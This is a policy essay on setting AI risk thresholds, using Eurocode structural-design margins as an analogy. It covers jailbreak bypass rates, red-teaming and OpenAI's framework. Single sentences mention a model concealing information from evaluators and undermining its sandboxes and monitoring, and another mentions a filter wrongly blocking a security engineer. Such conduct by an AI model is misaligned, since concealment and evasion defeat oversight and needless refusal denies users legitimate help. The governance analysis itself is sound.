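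The result can be coarse even with decent data, as it is for cyber risk. California and New York define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars of damage. A model that added a billion dollars a year to the $500 billion baseline used by Anterola and colleagues would raise it by 0.2 percent, too little to detect in a total uncertain by hundreds of billions. California's figure concerns a single incident, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that nobody could tell from annual totals whether a developer had kept to a limit of that size.

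One reply is to compare the limit with the pessimistic end of the estimate, so that a developer who knows little has to add protection or wait. Another is that capability thresholds have the same problem, because whoever chooses one must have some view of how much harm the capability would lead to. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) acknowledges that estimates for rare catastrophes are very uncertain, but concludes that capability evaluations do not necessarily replace them. Forecasters can also build a track record on more frequent events, as Abaluck suggests, such as security incidents short of disaster. That would help, though accuracy on common events is weak evidence of accuracy on a disaster that has never happened.

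Aviation's figures for random faults describe parts that nobody is trying to break, whereas an attacker whose jailbreak fails will try another and look for the weakest path, so a failure rate from last month's tests may be badly out of date. Attackers can also switch to a rival's product when one company improves its filters. That company's R then falls, but the danger to the public may not.

The reply is to repeat the estimate. When a new jailbreak spreads, f goes up, and the developer must restore the safeguard or restrict access to get back under a limit on deployed risk. A limit on unsafeguarded capability would not require either step, because the jailbreak leaves that capability unchanged. Caputo and colleagues would reclassify systems at set points from before training until after release. Repeating the estimate after release depends on monitoring that detects misuse, and the developer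 may have no monitoring for stolen or published weights.

Self-interest is the hardest objection to answer, because small biases in the estimate multiply. R is a product of four factors, so a company that lowers each by a third reduces R by 80 percent, and an outside critic might still find each number defensible.

Most proposals therefore take at least part of the job away from the developer. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate choice to set the limit. Abaluck would also take the risk estimate away from developers and give it to several forecasting systems of different origin, without telling developers which ones. Developers who deliberately hid information would face penalties, up to losing permission to train or deploy. But in Abaluck's analysis from June 2026, the best models forecast only about as well as the median public participant and worse than proven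 human forecasters. A developer or a misaligned model might also still conceal something.

Capability judgements come under similar pressure, as Karnofsky's account of Anthropic shows, so self-interest is a reason for outside assessment whichever quantity the threshold uses. But an outsider can check a capability score more easily than an estimate of R. An independent evaluator with the same model, tools and test can rerun a capability evaluation and should get a similar score, while two honest analysts' estimates of R could still differ tenfold.

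## How limit-state design separates ultimate and serviceability checks

The two beam checks described earlier come from limit-state design, the method used in the Eurocodes, Europe's shared standards for structural design. The common rules are in the first Eurocode, EN 1990, which the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) published in editions dated 2002 and 2023. BSI's *Eurocode — Basis of structural and geotechnical design* (2026), the British version, includes a March 2026 amendment and gives March 2028 as the deadline for withdrawing conflicting national standards. CEN's *Eurocode* (2020), the draft issued for comment, sets out the newer rules in detail. *EN 1990 ‘Eurocode’* (Formichi, 2025), a presentation by the chair of the committee responsible, gives the same main load factors for the final version. The probability theory behind the method is in the Probabilistic Model Code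 of the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), an international group of reliability specialists.

### From one safety factor to several

Engineers used to design with permissible stresses. They calculated the stress in a steel beam under its expected loads and kept it below the yield stress (the stress at which steel starts to stretch permanently) divided by a safety factor. Taras (2021), in *Structural Reliability*, puts the factor at around 1.7 in about 1950. For steel that yielded at 240 megapascals (MPa, or newtons per square millimetre), the permissible stress was about 141 MPa.

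Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Eurocodes reliability basics* explains that this one number had to cover every uncertainty at once: weak steel, heavy loads and errors in the calculation. It gave a tank full of water the same protection as a roof under snow, although engineers know the weight of water far better than next winter's snowfall. Partial factors separate these uncertainties. In CEN's draft, the usual factor is 1.2 for permanent water pressure, 1.35 for other permanent loads and 1.5 for most variable loads, such as snow, wind and people.

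Explicit limits on the probability of failure came later than the safety factor. *Target reliability in (building) codes of practice* (Vrouwenvelder, 2023) dates the research behind these limits to 1970–1985 and its use in codes to the years after.

### Design situations and characteristic values

An engineer first lists the situations the structure must withstand. Persistent situations are those of normal use, and transient ones are temporary, such as construction or repair. Accidental situations include fire, explosion, impact and local failure, and earthquakes are a separate category. The second edition adds fatigue, the damage that repeated stress causes. Normal use can still be demanding. Denton (2010), in *EN1990*, points out that it includes heavy vehicles for a highway bridge, because the bridge is built to carry them.

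The engineer then needs a number for each load and each strength. Because these quantities vary, the calculation starts from a characteristic value, which has a stated position in the range of possible values:

- For the weight of the structure, which varies little, it is usually the average.
- For wind and snow, it is the level with a 2 percent chance of being exceeded in any one year.
- For the strength of a material, it is normally the level that 95 percent of the material would reach.

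With a 2 percent chance per year of exceeding the characteristic snow load, the chance of exceeding it at least once in 50 years is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent. A building will therefore probably experience that load, and the partial factor has to cover any heavier load.

### The ultimate check

A structure can reach an ultimate limit state by breaking, buckling, overturning or deforming too far, according to JCSS's *Principles of limit state design*. To check that it will not, the engineer multiplies the loads by their partial factors, calculates their combined effect, and compares it with a resistance based on reduced strengths:

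E_d ≤ R_d

E_d is the design effect of the loads, such as the bending in a beam, and R_d is the design resistance to that effect. With a permanent load G, a main variable load Q₁ and a second variable load Q₂, the usual design load is:

1.35 G + 1.5 Q₁ + 1.5 ψ₀ Q₂

The factor ψ₀ is below 1 for most loads because two independent loads rarely peak together. For an office building with the full floor load as the main load, for example, the engineer counts only 0.6 of the characteristic wind load. The engineer then repeats the calculation with wind as the main load and 0.7 of the floor load.

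Each load factor covers the chance that the load is worse than its characteristic value and the chance that the engineer's model misjudges its effect. Factors on strength cover the equivalent uncertainties in the material and in the resistance model. *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes* (Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen, 2023) lists typical strength factors of 1.5 for concrete in compression, 1.3 for timber and 1.15 for steel reinforcing bars. The factor for structural steel is 1.0, but its characteristic strength already includes a margin, since only about one piece in 10,000 would fall below it in the paper's model.

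For cables and fabric roofs, the engineer applies the factor to the tension rather than to the load, because the tension grows more slowly than the load. Multiplying the load by 1.5 would raise the tension by less than 50%.

Some loads help keep a structure standing. On a beam with an overhanging end, people standing on the overhang tend to tip it, while people on the main span hold it down. The engineer multiplies the weight of the people on the overhang by 1.5 and ignores the people on the main span. Permanent weight can also either tip the beam or hold it down, and the two editions treat it differently. In an example from Formichi, with an overhang about 0.7 times as long as the main span, the old edition required an anchor at the far support once the variable load on the overhang exceeded 0.47 times the permanent load. The new edition raises that limit to 0.63, because the old factors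 for this check did not follow the calibration used for other ultimate checks.

### The serviceability checks

The serviceability check has a similar form:

E_d ≤ C_d

Here E_d might be a deflection and C_d the most that is acceptable. The load factors are all 1.0, so the engineer makes no allowance for loads above their characteristic values. What changes from one check to another is how much of the variable load to include. CEN uses three main combinations, shown here for an office with one variable load:

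| Combination | Share of office load | How often the actual load is higher | Usual purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characteristic | 1.0 | Rarely | Lasting damage, such as cracked partitions |
| Frequent | 0.5 | About 1 percent of the time | Temporary problems, such as discomfort |
| Quasi-permanent | 0.3 | About half the time | Appearance and slow effects, such as creep |

The load combination used in a serviceability check depends largely on whether the problem goes away when the load is removed. If a floor bends too far during a crowded party and recovers when the guests leave, it has exceeded a reversible limit state. If the bending cracks a plaster wall, the limit state is irreversible, because the crack stays until someone repairs it. The same bending can exceed both limit states. Denton explains that engineers accept a lower probability of irreversible problems and therefore check for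 them under a heavier combination of loads.

When exceeding a limit causes irreversible damage, the first exceedance counts as failure. Exceeding an ultimate limit state is almost always irreversible. When the effects are reversible, JCSS allows other definitions of failure. For example, a floor might fail only if it stays beyond the limit for too long or exceeds it too many times. JCSS also allows intermediate limit states, such as the point beyond which a plant can no longer shut down safely after an earthquake.

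Engineers have more freedom over serviceability limits than over the safety factors in ultimate checks. CEN, the European standards body, suggests maximum deflections, but countries may set their own, and the parties to a project may often agree on different ones. A laboratory with delicate instruments may need a much stiffer floor than a warehouse.

### Both checks on one beam

Consider a beam in an office floor that spans 6 metres and rests freely on a support at each end. It carries a permanent load of 10 kilonewtons per metre (kN/m), including its own weight, and an office load of 8 kN/m from people and furniture. Ten kilonewtons is roughly the weight of one tonne.

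For the ultimate check, the design load is:

1.35 × 10 + 1.5 × 8 = 25.5 kN/m

The greatest bending moment, at midspan, is wL²/8, where w is the load per metre and L is the span. This gives 25.5 × 6² ÷ 8, or about 114.8 kilonewton-metres (kNm), which the beam must resist.

For appearance, the engineer uses the quasi-permanent load:

10 + 0.3 × 8 = 12.4 kN/m

This is less than half the ultimate load. The sag is 5wL⁴/(384EI), where w is the load per unit length, L is the span, E is the stiffness of the material and I depends on the size and shape of the cross-section. CEN suggests limiting the sag to 1/250 of the span, or 24 millimetres.

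Two standard steel I-beams, each held by the floor slab so it cannot twist sideways, give opposite results. Beam A is 240 millimetres deep and yields at 355 MPa. Beam B is 270 millimetres deep but yields at 235 MPa.

| Check | Requirement | Beam A | Beam B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength, at 25.5 kN/m | Resist at least 114.8 kNm | 130.1: passes | 113.7: fails |
| Appearance, at 12.4 kN/m | Sag no more than 24 mm | 25.6: fails | 17.2: passes |
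| Comfort, from half the office load | Sag no more than 20 mm | 8.3: passes | 5.6: passes |
| Brittle partitions, from the full office load | Sag no more than 12 mm | 16.5: fails | 11.1: passes |

Beam A is strong enough but too flexible, and beam B is stiff enough but slightly too weak. Ordinary structural steels vary greatly in yield strength but have almost the same stiffness, about 210,000 MPa. A stronger steel lets the engineer choose a smaller beam, which bends more. Raising the ultimate load factors would not guarantee a stiffer floor, because the engineer could keep the beam the same size and use stronger steel.

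Fixing one problem may leave others unsolved. A manufacturer could build beam A with a 5-millimetre upward curve, called a precamber, which would reduce its visible sag to 20.6 millimetres and pass the appearance check. The partitions would still crack, because the office load would push the beam down by the same 16.5 millimetres. Making beam B from the stronger steel would raise its resistance to about 172 kNm, and it would then pass all four checks.

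CEN lets engineers omit the check for one limit if another check proves that the structure cannot exceed it. The strength check may well be enough for a short, heavily loaded beam, but the beam discussed here needs both checks.

### Reliability targets and consequence classes

The partial factors are a practical substitute for calculating a probability of failure. For the beam, failure means that the resistance R minus the load effect E is below zero. Reliability engineers express the probability of this, P_f, through an index called β:

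P_f = Φ(−β)

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If R − E follows a normal distribution, β is the number of standard deviations between its average and zero, so a higher β means a safer structure.

The target depends on what a failure would do. CEN sorts structures into consequence classes (CC) and links each to a multiplier on the unfavourable load factors and to a suggested reliability target for ultimate limit states:

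| Class | Examples | Multiplier | β over 50 years | Failure probability over 50 years | β over one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC1 | Farm and storage buildings | 0.9 | 3.3 | About 1 in 1,000 | 4.2 |
| CC2 | Homes and offices | 1.0 | 3.8 | About 1 in 10,000 | 4.7 |
| CC3 | Grandstands and concert halls | 1.1 | 4.3 | About 1 in 100,000 | 5.2 |

A change of about a tenth in the design load therefore corresponds to a tenfold change in the target probability. In a farm building with the same loads, the required resistance would fall to 103.3 kNm and beam B would be strong enough. In a CC3 building, it would rise to 126.2 kNm. Beam A would pass the strength check in all three classes but still sag too far in each, because the multiplier does not apply to serviceability checks.

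The second edition also adds a lowest consequence class, CC0, and a highest, CC4. Engineers may use other rules for CC0, and structures in CC4 can need provisions beyond those in the Eurocodes. National authorities set the final targets for all classes.

A value of β means little without its reference period. JCSS's *Target Reliability* gives a tentative one-year target of 4.2 for ordinary structures with moderate consequences of failure, such as office buildings, while CEN's 3.8 applies to 50 years. If every year were independent, a one-year β of 4.2 would allow a failure probability of about 1 in 1,500 over 50 years, roughly nine times what CEN's target allows. A beam that was too weak last year is still too weak this year, so years are not fully independent and the real difference is smaller.

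JCSS suggests a one-year target reliability index of 1.3 to 2.3 for irreversible serviceability failures, which corresponds to a failure probability of about 1 in 10 to 1 in 100. Its target probability for the ordinary ultimate case is about 1 in 100,000. The difference is this large because JCSS defines serviceability failures as those that do not kill or injure anyone.

JCSS also lets the reliability target depend on the cost of safety. Where consequences are large, it suggests an annual failure probability of about 1 in a million if extra safety is cheap, but 1 in 10,000 if it is expensive. Very uncertain loads, such as those from many accidents and earthquakes, can justify a lower reliability target because high reliability would cost too much. A part likely to break without warning should meet a higher target than one that bends visibly first. JCSS recommends a full cost-benefit analysis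 if the total cost, including the direct cost of a failure, would exceed about ten times the cost of construction and the loss would also be large in absolute terms. That analysis may show that the structure should not be built.

None of these probabilities includes human error. A designer may misplace a decimal point or a contractor may leave out reinforcement, and CEN warns that such mistakes strongly influence observed failure rates. The partial factors are not meant to cover these mistakes, so CEN relies on competent staff, inspection and design checks, which become stricter with the consequence class. By default, designers of CC1 buildings may check their own work, whereas CC3 calls for extended independent checking.

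### Removing a column

Partial factors also cannot cover every accident, such as a lorry hitting a column or a gas explosion. EN 1990 therefore requires structures to be robust, so that an unforeseen event does not cause disproportionate damage. Formichi illustrates the danger with Ronan Point, a London tower block where a gas explosion in one flat brought down a corner of the building in 1968.

One way to test for robustness is notional column removal. The engineer deletes a column from the model, regardless of what might destroy it, and checks whether the remaining structure can carry the load by another route. Some local damage is acceptable, but it must not keep spreading. The engineer then restores the column and repeats the test with others.

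The check belongs to the accidental design situation, in which the load factors fall to 1.0. Losing a column is rare, especially while the floor is carrying its greatest load. The engineer therefore counts the permanent load but only the frequent or quasi-permanent part of the main variable load. For the office beam, the design load is then 14 or 12.4 kN/m instead of 25.5 kN/m.

But the structure is much weaker in this state. Suppose the lost column stood between two 6-metre beams joined firmly enough to act as one 12-metre beam. The bending moment grows with the square of the span, so even a load of 12.4 kN/m produces 223 kNm, nearly twice the 114.8 kNm of the ordinary ultimate check. Beam B in the stronger steel would fail at 172 kNm. The building would need another way to carry the load, such as upper storeys that can bridge the gap, or connections strong enough for the beams to hang across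 it like a cable.

This test can catch some problems that the partial factors leave out. The European Commission's *Major Concepts of the EN Eurocodes* includes the consequences of human error among the events a robust structure should survive. But CEN considers ordinary Eurocode design robust enough for most structures, and asks for extra measures only where an authority or the parties to a project specify them. Europe is still working towards a common approach, and the European Commission's *Just published* (2024) announced a technical report with that purpose.

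### Where the factors come from

Code writers can derive a simple partial factor from the target β. Suppose a permanent load follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 percent of its average. CEN gives 0.7 as a typical weight for the main load, so with a β of 3.8 the design load is:

average × (1 + 0.7 × 3.8 × 0.10) = 1.27 × average

Adding about 7 percent for errors in the model would bring the factor to 1.35. For a strength with the same relative variation and a lognormal distribution, the typical weight is 0.8. The design strength is then about 0.74 times the central value and the characteristic strength about 0.85 times, so the partial factor is 0.85 ÷ 0.74, or 1.15.

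The weights are below 1 because an unusually heavy load is unlikely to fall on an unusually weak beam. In this example, the load has about a 1-in-250 chance of exceeding its design value, and the beam's strength has about a 1-in-850 chance of falling below its design value. Both chances are much higher than the overall target failure probability of about 1 in 14,000.

A code has to use a few factors for thousands of kinds of structure, so its writers calibrate them as a set. They choose representative structures, design each with a trial set of factors, and calculate the resulting β values. They then adjust the factors to minimise:

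D = Σᵢ wᵢ (βᵢ − β_target)²

The weight wᵢ gives common structures more influence. If existing designs seem safe enough, CEN uses their average reliability as the target for the new factors.

Past practice can also override the result. In *Reliability background of the Eurocodes*, quoted by Formichi, Vrouwenvelder, Dimova and colleagues found that factors of 1.35 and 1.5 met the target of 3.8 on average, but optimisation produced 1.20 for permanent loads, 1.60 for loads from people and furniture, 1.94 for wind and 2.35 for snow. They advised caution about adopting the optimised factors because the theory was open to question, nothing in the record of existing structures made the change urgent, and the economic consequences could be far-reaching.

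The change would hardly affect the office beam, whose design load would fall from 25.5 to 24.8 kN/m. But the design load for a light roof with 2 kN/m of permanent load and 8 kN/m of snow would rise by 44 percent, from 14.7 to 21.2 kN/m.

### Where the method is criticised

The main criticism is that simple factors produce uneven safety. Köhler and colleagues calculated β for 810 combinations of material, type of failure and load. With the standard load formula, the weighted average was 3.74, close to the target of 3.8, but individual values ran from 2.4 to 4.5. These correspond to failure probabilities over 50 years of about 1 in 120 and 1 in 300,000. Separate factors for wind, snow and floor loads cut the standard deviation of β from 0.46 to 0.24. Köhler and colleagues object that structures that are safer than necessary waste material, which they see as a major obstacle to sustainable building.

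Countries can also choose between three load formulas. Two of them reduce the factor on permanent load by 15 percent when the variable load is at its full value, and require a second calculation without that reduction. Their results were more consistent but averaged only 3.51 and 3.48. With either formula, the design load on the office beam would be 23.5 kN/m and the required resistance 105.6 kNm. Beam B, which fails under the standard formula, would then be strong enough, so the same beam could pass in one country and fail in another.

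Köhler and colleagues note that, after about 20 years of experience, nobody has reported higher failure rates in countries that use the less demanding formulas. This is good evidence that none of the formulas is badly unsafe, but weak evidence on whether the true average is 3.5 or 3.8, because such failures are rare and human error causes many of them.

The calculated values also depend heavily on the assumed distributions of load and strength. *Lifetime and annual structural reliability implicitly required by the Eurocodes* (2025) reports averages generally above the target, but also a large scatter and a non-negligible share of design situations below it. The unevenness is the more secure finding, because both studies report it while their results for the average differ.

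In *Reliability levels obtained by Eurocode partial factor design*, Meinen and Steenbergen recommend smaller changes than the optimised factors would require: a lower factor on self-weight for materials that vary little, and slightly higher factors for wind and snow. They also recommend basing reliability targets on one year instead of 50. The debate continued in 2025, when Formichi, Landi and Croce proposed their own method in *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors*.

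These studies mostly concern ultimate limit states. Serviceability has had less formal calibration, and JCSS gives no general reliability target for reversible limit states. Beam A exceeded the limit of 1/250 of the span by 1.6 millimetres, but that limit is a suggested value, and the client and engineer might reasonably have agreed on a different one.

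## The case for two thresholds with separate margins

Supporters of two thresholds want developers to check a model's unsafeguarded capability against one limit and the risk of its deployed configuration against another. They can accept much of the criticism of using either check alone. A capability test leaves out the safeguards, and an estimate of deployed risk depends on guesses that a developer has reason to bias in its own favour.

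The two measurements also go wrong in different ways. Evaluators may fail to draw out an ability that a patient attacker would find. Red teams, the testers who attack a system to expose its weaknesses, may miss a jailbreak. A single margin on the final risk figure would have to cover both mistakes, much as the old safety factor for steel covered both weak metal and heavy snow. If each measurement has its own margin, a developer that gets better at drawing out a model's abilities can narrow the capability margin without changing the other.

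### OpenAI's before-and-after scores

OpenAI tried a version of this in its first safety framework. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), evaluators were to run the same tests on two versions of each model, one without safeguards and one with them. They would rate each version low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. The consequences of a rating depended on which version had earned it:

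| Rating | Version without safeguards | Version with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | No special requirement | OpenAI may deploy the model |
| High | Security must aim to prevent theft of the weights | OpenAI may keep developing the model but not deploy it |
| Critical | As for high, plus dependable evidence that the model will not start critical-risk tasks uninstructed | OpenAI must stop work that makes the model more capable |

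For example, a model without safeguards rated high if it meaningfully helped someone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, create a biological threat. OpenAI then had to protect the model's weights, however well its refusals worked. If safeguards left the model useful only to existing experts, its second rating, which took safeguards into account, was medium and OpenAI could deploy it. Restricting access to trusted users could help lower this second rating.

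The framework put no numerical margin on either rating, but it provided a margin in time by having OpenAI act when it forecast that a model would reach a level. In one of its hypothetical scenarios, staff discover a better prompting technique and predict that a model still in training will be critical in cybersecurity within six months. OpenAI pauses the training until safeguards can keep the second rating at high or below.

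The scheme's weakness was that it graded safeguards on a capability scale. Suppose a model refuses 99 dangerous requests in 100 and gives full help with the last one. The scale describes what a model can do but not how often it does it, so evaluators could defend either a low or a high rating. OpenAI wanted them to look for the "worst known case" in both versions. Taken literally, this meant any known jailbreak would restore the original rating, and jailbreaks were easy to find in 2023.

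OpenAI replaced the paired ratings in April 2025. It now compares capability with thresholds called High and Critical, and assesses safeguards in a separate report that covers residual risk. Each safeguard is supposed to have its own measure of effectiveness and a level it must reach. OpenAI also explained that reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability, which the shared scale had obscured.

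The new version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dropped the low and medium levels because OpenAI had not used them in practice. The commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* defends them as a scale for comparing models, from no danger to a model that nobody should train further. The lower levels would also help with margins, since a company that records only whether a model has crossed a threshold cannot show how far below it the model was.

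### Two thresholds in sequence

In a February 2025 brief, the Frontier Model Forum left open how companies might use different types of threshold together. Four months later, its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) described a common pattern. A model crosses an "enabling capability threshold" if its abilities could enable extreme harm when it is deployed without additional safeguards. The developer must then decide whether the model, with safeguards added, meets an "acceptable deployment threshold". A similar threshold can govern further training.

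The deployment decision depends on the capability results, how well the safeguards are expected to work, and how well society could withstand an attack. It can also depend on the form of release. Meta, for instance, assigned a risk level to the proposed deployment, which might be closed, limited or open-weight.

This order saves work because a developer does not have to build costly safeguards for a model that could not help anyone cause a disaster. It also gives the developer a definite signal for when to start building them. But if evaluators miss a dangerous capability, nobody does the deployment check. Under OpenAI's 2023 scheme, evaluators would at least have tested both versions.

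The capability threshold should have its own margin, because even a generous margin on deployed risk has no effect on a model that tests below the capability threshold and so never has its deployed risk assessed. In the earlier example of a test that misses one dangerous capability in four, a model with a clean result still had about a 6 percent chance of being dangerous. The developer could set the capability threshold lower, so that it also examines the safeguards of models that come close to the dangerous level.

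Safeguards need a different kind of margin, one that allows for a sudden drop in performance when a new jailbreak spreads. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), red teams should attack a system as the developer will deploy it, because safeguards that work individually can have weaknesses in combination. The Forum expects such tests to stay useful for longer than capability benchmarks, which lose their value once models get nearly everything right, but a new jailbreak can still make the test results out of date.

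### Linking capability, safeguards and risk

The most developed proposal is in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). It starts with a risk tolerance, preferably a probability and a severity per year, which the developer turns into pairs of thresholds. Each pair has one threshold for a "key risk indicator", usually a capability score, and one for a "key control indicator", which measures how well the safeguards work. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own, and development stops until it does.

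In one fictional example, a developer must protect a model's weights to level 3 on a published security scale if the model scores 60 percent on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. The requirement is meant to keep the yearly risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1 percent.

The developer could survey experts to find a score with that kind of meaning. It might ask them which task a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by 10 percentage points. A collection of such tasks would make a benchmark on which a given score corresponded to an estimated amount of risk. The indicator for deployed safeguards could be a score on a jailbreak test or the number of successful jailbreaks per month.

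Any two of the risk tolerance, the capability threshold and the safeguard threshold determine the third. Campos and colleagues observe that few safeguards exist against the most serious risks, so in practice a developer often has to treat its safeguards as fixed and limit capability.

If the capability threshold is derived from the risk tolerance and the safeguards, then the tolerance is the only independent limit, and the paired thresholds are a way of enforcing it. A developer with good enough safeguards could deploy a model of any capability. Supporters of a separate cap on capability therefore need a reason to doubt that safeguards can ever be relied on that much.

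### Where the comparison with a beam breaks down

The engineers' terms "ultimate check" and "serviceability check" do not fit the elicited evaluation and the test of the deployed configuration. An ultimate check compares a load with a strength. A model's capability is like the load, because it is what the safeguards have to hold back, and the safeguards are like the strength of the beam. The elicited evaluation measures only the capability, so it cannot show whether the safeguards are strong enough.

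A capability threshold works more like a consequence class. The Eurocodes' target failure probability falls about tenfold with each higher class, and a developer could similarly require a jailbreak rate ten times lower for a model that can help a state weapons programme than for one that can help a novice. A barn stays in the same class as long as its use doesn't change, but a model may move up a tier because somebody finds a better way to prompt it.

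Testing with the safeguards off resembles removing a column from a building to see whether the rest holds. The equivalent for AI would be to switch off the filters, attack the model while refusals and account monitoring stay on, then restore the filters and switch off another safeguard. Elicited evaluations usually remove every safeguard at once and record only what the model can do. That is the right test for stolen weights, but it does not show whether a public product depends too heavily on a single filter.

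A more serious problem is that the JCSS definition of serviceability excludes failures that cost lives. If a deployed model helps a terrorist during ordinary use and people die, an engineer would count that as an ultimate failure. Serviceability checks for AI would cover nuisances, such as a filter that blocks a security engineer who is trying to patch a flaw. Developers need limits on these too, since a model that refused everything would pass any test of misuse.

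Attackers also differ from loads because they look for the weakest safeguard. Engineers can use smaller partial factors because an unusually heavy load is unlikely to fall on an unusually weak beam. AI developers should not make the same reduction, because skilled attackers would target the weak safeguards. A capable model may even undermine its own safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers models that could bypass the sandboxes and monitoring meant to contain them.

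Developers also should not copy the lower reliability targets that structural engineers use for very uncertain loads, such as earthquakes. An AI release, unlike an earthquake, can be postponed, and a lower target for uncertain cases would reward a company for knowing little about its safeguards.

| In structural design | Closest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|
| Load | Elicited capability, together with the number and skill of attackers |
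| Strength | Safeguards |
| Consequence class | Capability tier |
| Ultimate check | Catastrophic risk of the deployed configuration, compared with a limit |
| Removing a column | Attacking the system with one safeguard switched off |
| Serviceability check | Limits on wrongly blocked requests and other minor problems |

The practice of giving each uncertain quantity its own margin does carry over, and it can change a decision.

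### A worked example

Suppose a company wants to release a model to the public and will accept at most 0.1 AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure per year, or roughly a 10 percent chance of one each year. Campos and colleagues use this figure to illustrate a risk tolerance. It is far laxer than the limits for aircraft or nuclear plants. The other numbers in this example are invented.

The company expects 200 serious attempts a year to get the model's help. In tests, 2 percent of attempts get past the safeguards. Evaluators estimate that an attacker who does get the model's full help will succeed 1 percent of the time. The expected number of attacks is:

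200 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.04 a year

The release passes. But real attackers may be more skilled or more persistent than the testers, so the company multiplies the bypass rate by 5:

200 × (5 × 0.02) × 0.01 = 0.2 a year

Now it fails. The company improves its filters until only 0.5 percent of test attempts get through, and keeps the same margin:

200 × (5 × 0.005) × 0.01 = 0.05 a year

The release passes again. Vetting users could also have helped, but with the old filters, halving the number of attempts would only have brought the risk down to the limit.

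The answer would be the same if the company had multiplied the whole result by 5, but attaching the factor to the bypass rate matters when new evidence arrives. A longer red-team exercise with better attackers might justify lowering the factor to 3, but not lowering a margin for capabilities that the evaluators had missed.

The example also suggests a reason to cap capability separately. With 200 attempts, a limit of 0.1 and a factor of 5, the highest acceptable bypass rate is 0.01 percent divided by the attacker's chance of success. The earlier limit on what a clean record can prove, about 3/n after n trials, applies to red teams too, so the burden of proof rises with the model's capability:

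| Attacker's chance of success with the model's help | Highest acceptable bypass rate in tests | Failed attempts needed to show it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 300 |
| 2% | 0.5% | 600 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 50% | 0.02% | 15,000 |

If the company can manage only 3,000 realistic attempts, it cannot show that a model above the 10 percent row is safe to release, even if the safeguards are good enough. This cap comes from the limits of testing, so better testing would raise it. In practice the cap should probably be lower, because red-team attempts are rarely independent. A team that tries variations on the same trick 3,000 times learns much less than the formula assumes.

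The risk of stolen weights is another reason to use two thresholds. Suppose criminals have a 10 percent chance of stealing the weights each year, and would then make 100 attempts without safeguards, each with a 1 percent chance of success. The expected number of attacks from theft alone is 0.1 × 100 × 0.01, or 0.1 a year, which is the entire limit. Better filters would not reduce this risk, but a capability threshold that triggers stronger security, as OpenAI's did in 2023, addresses it directly.

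The two routes must also share the limit. JCSS recommends a higher level of reliability for structures with several equally important ways to fail, and Campos and colleagues describe the risk tolerance as a budget to divide among scenarios. The company might allow 0.06 attacks a year through the public product and 0.04 through theft. The improved filters already meet the first allowance. To meet the second, the company would have to cut the chance of theft from 10 percent to 4 percent, before adding any margin for error in that estimate.

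### Counting the same uncertainty twice

Separate margins make the purpose of each clearer, but they also make it possible to allow for the same doubt more than once. The factor of 5 in the example covers the difference between testers and real attackers. It is reasonable if the 2 percent bypass rate came from ordinary testers. But if the company hired the best jailbreakers it could find, explained its filters to them and gave them months to work, the 2 percent already reflects a very strong attacker. Multiplying it by 5 then allows for the attacker's skill twice, and turns a pass at 0.04 into a failure at 0.2.

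A fixed factor would encourage weak testing. Suppose ordinary testers get past the same safeguards only 0.4 percent of the time. With the factor of 5, the company would report 0.04 attacks a year and pass. A rival with identical safeguards and an expert red team would report 0.2 and fail. A rule that sets the size of a margin therefore also has to specify the test.

The same thing can happen with capability. Suppose evaluators think better elicitation could double an attacker's chance of success from 1 to 2 percent. With the improved filters, the estimate rises from 0.05 to 0.1 attacks a year, which just meets the limit. A reviewer who has not seen their reasoning then doubles the total, in case the model is more capable than the tests showed. The release fails at 0.2 because the reviewer has repeated the evaluators' correction.

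OpenAI's 2023 framework based both of its ratings on the worst known case, so a clever new prompt could have raised both. This was acceptable because OpenAI compared each rating with its own rule and never multiplied the two together. The same uncertainty can properly affect both the capability check and the deployment check, but each check should include only one margin for it.

The opposite mistake, in which nobody adds a margin, is more dangerous. It can happen when the evaluators report exactly what they measured and expect the deployment team to add a margin, while the deployment team assumes the evaluators already have. A written list can prevent both mistakes if it names every uncertainty, the number it affects and the person responsible for its margin.

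### Complexity and false precision

A company that adopts this scheme needs limits and margins for several kinds of harm, tiers of capability and forms of release. Critics can reasonably ask whether anyone will maintain them all. Much of the work is unavoidable, however, because a company that adds safeguards to a dangerous model has to decide whether they are good enough. A company that checks capability first can also skip the assessment of deployed risk for weaker models, just as engineers may skip a check when another one guarantees the result.

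Companies can also spread the work over time. Campos and colleagues propose that developers set the risk tolerance, the thresholds and the planned safeguards before the final training run, and leave the measurements and a search for unexpected dangers for later. OpenAI expects most deployments to need few safeguards beyond those it has already built and tested for earlier deployments.

The added complexity is a harder problem to fix, because each extra number is another that a company under pressure can adjust. Publishing the margins before the results come in would make such adjustments more visible but would not prevent them.

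The objection about false precision is stronger, because nobody has measured a factor of 5 for jailbreaks. Campos and colleagues concede that linking capabilities to risks numerically is still difficult.

Engineers' safety factors also depend partly on judgment. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) gives the example of a bridge designer who divides the strength of the steel by 3. The designer can easily work out some of the uncertainties behind that number, and includes an allowance for others that are much harder to work out. No formula determines how large the allowance should be, so society relies on a safety culture around the designer. A margin can therefore be useful without being exact. But AI developers have nothing comparable to bridge designers' long record of bridges that stayed up. According to the paper, AI systems that learn from people are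 also likely to behave in ways that are harder to analyse than a bridge.

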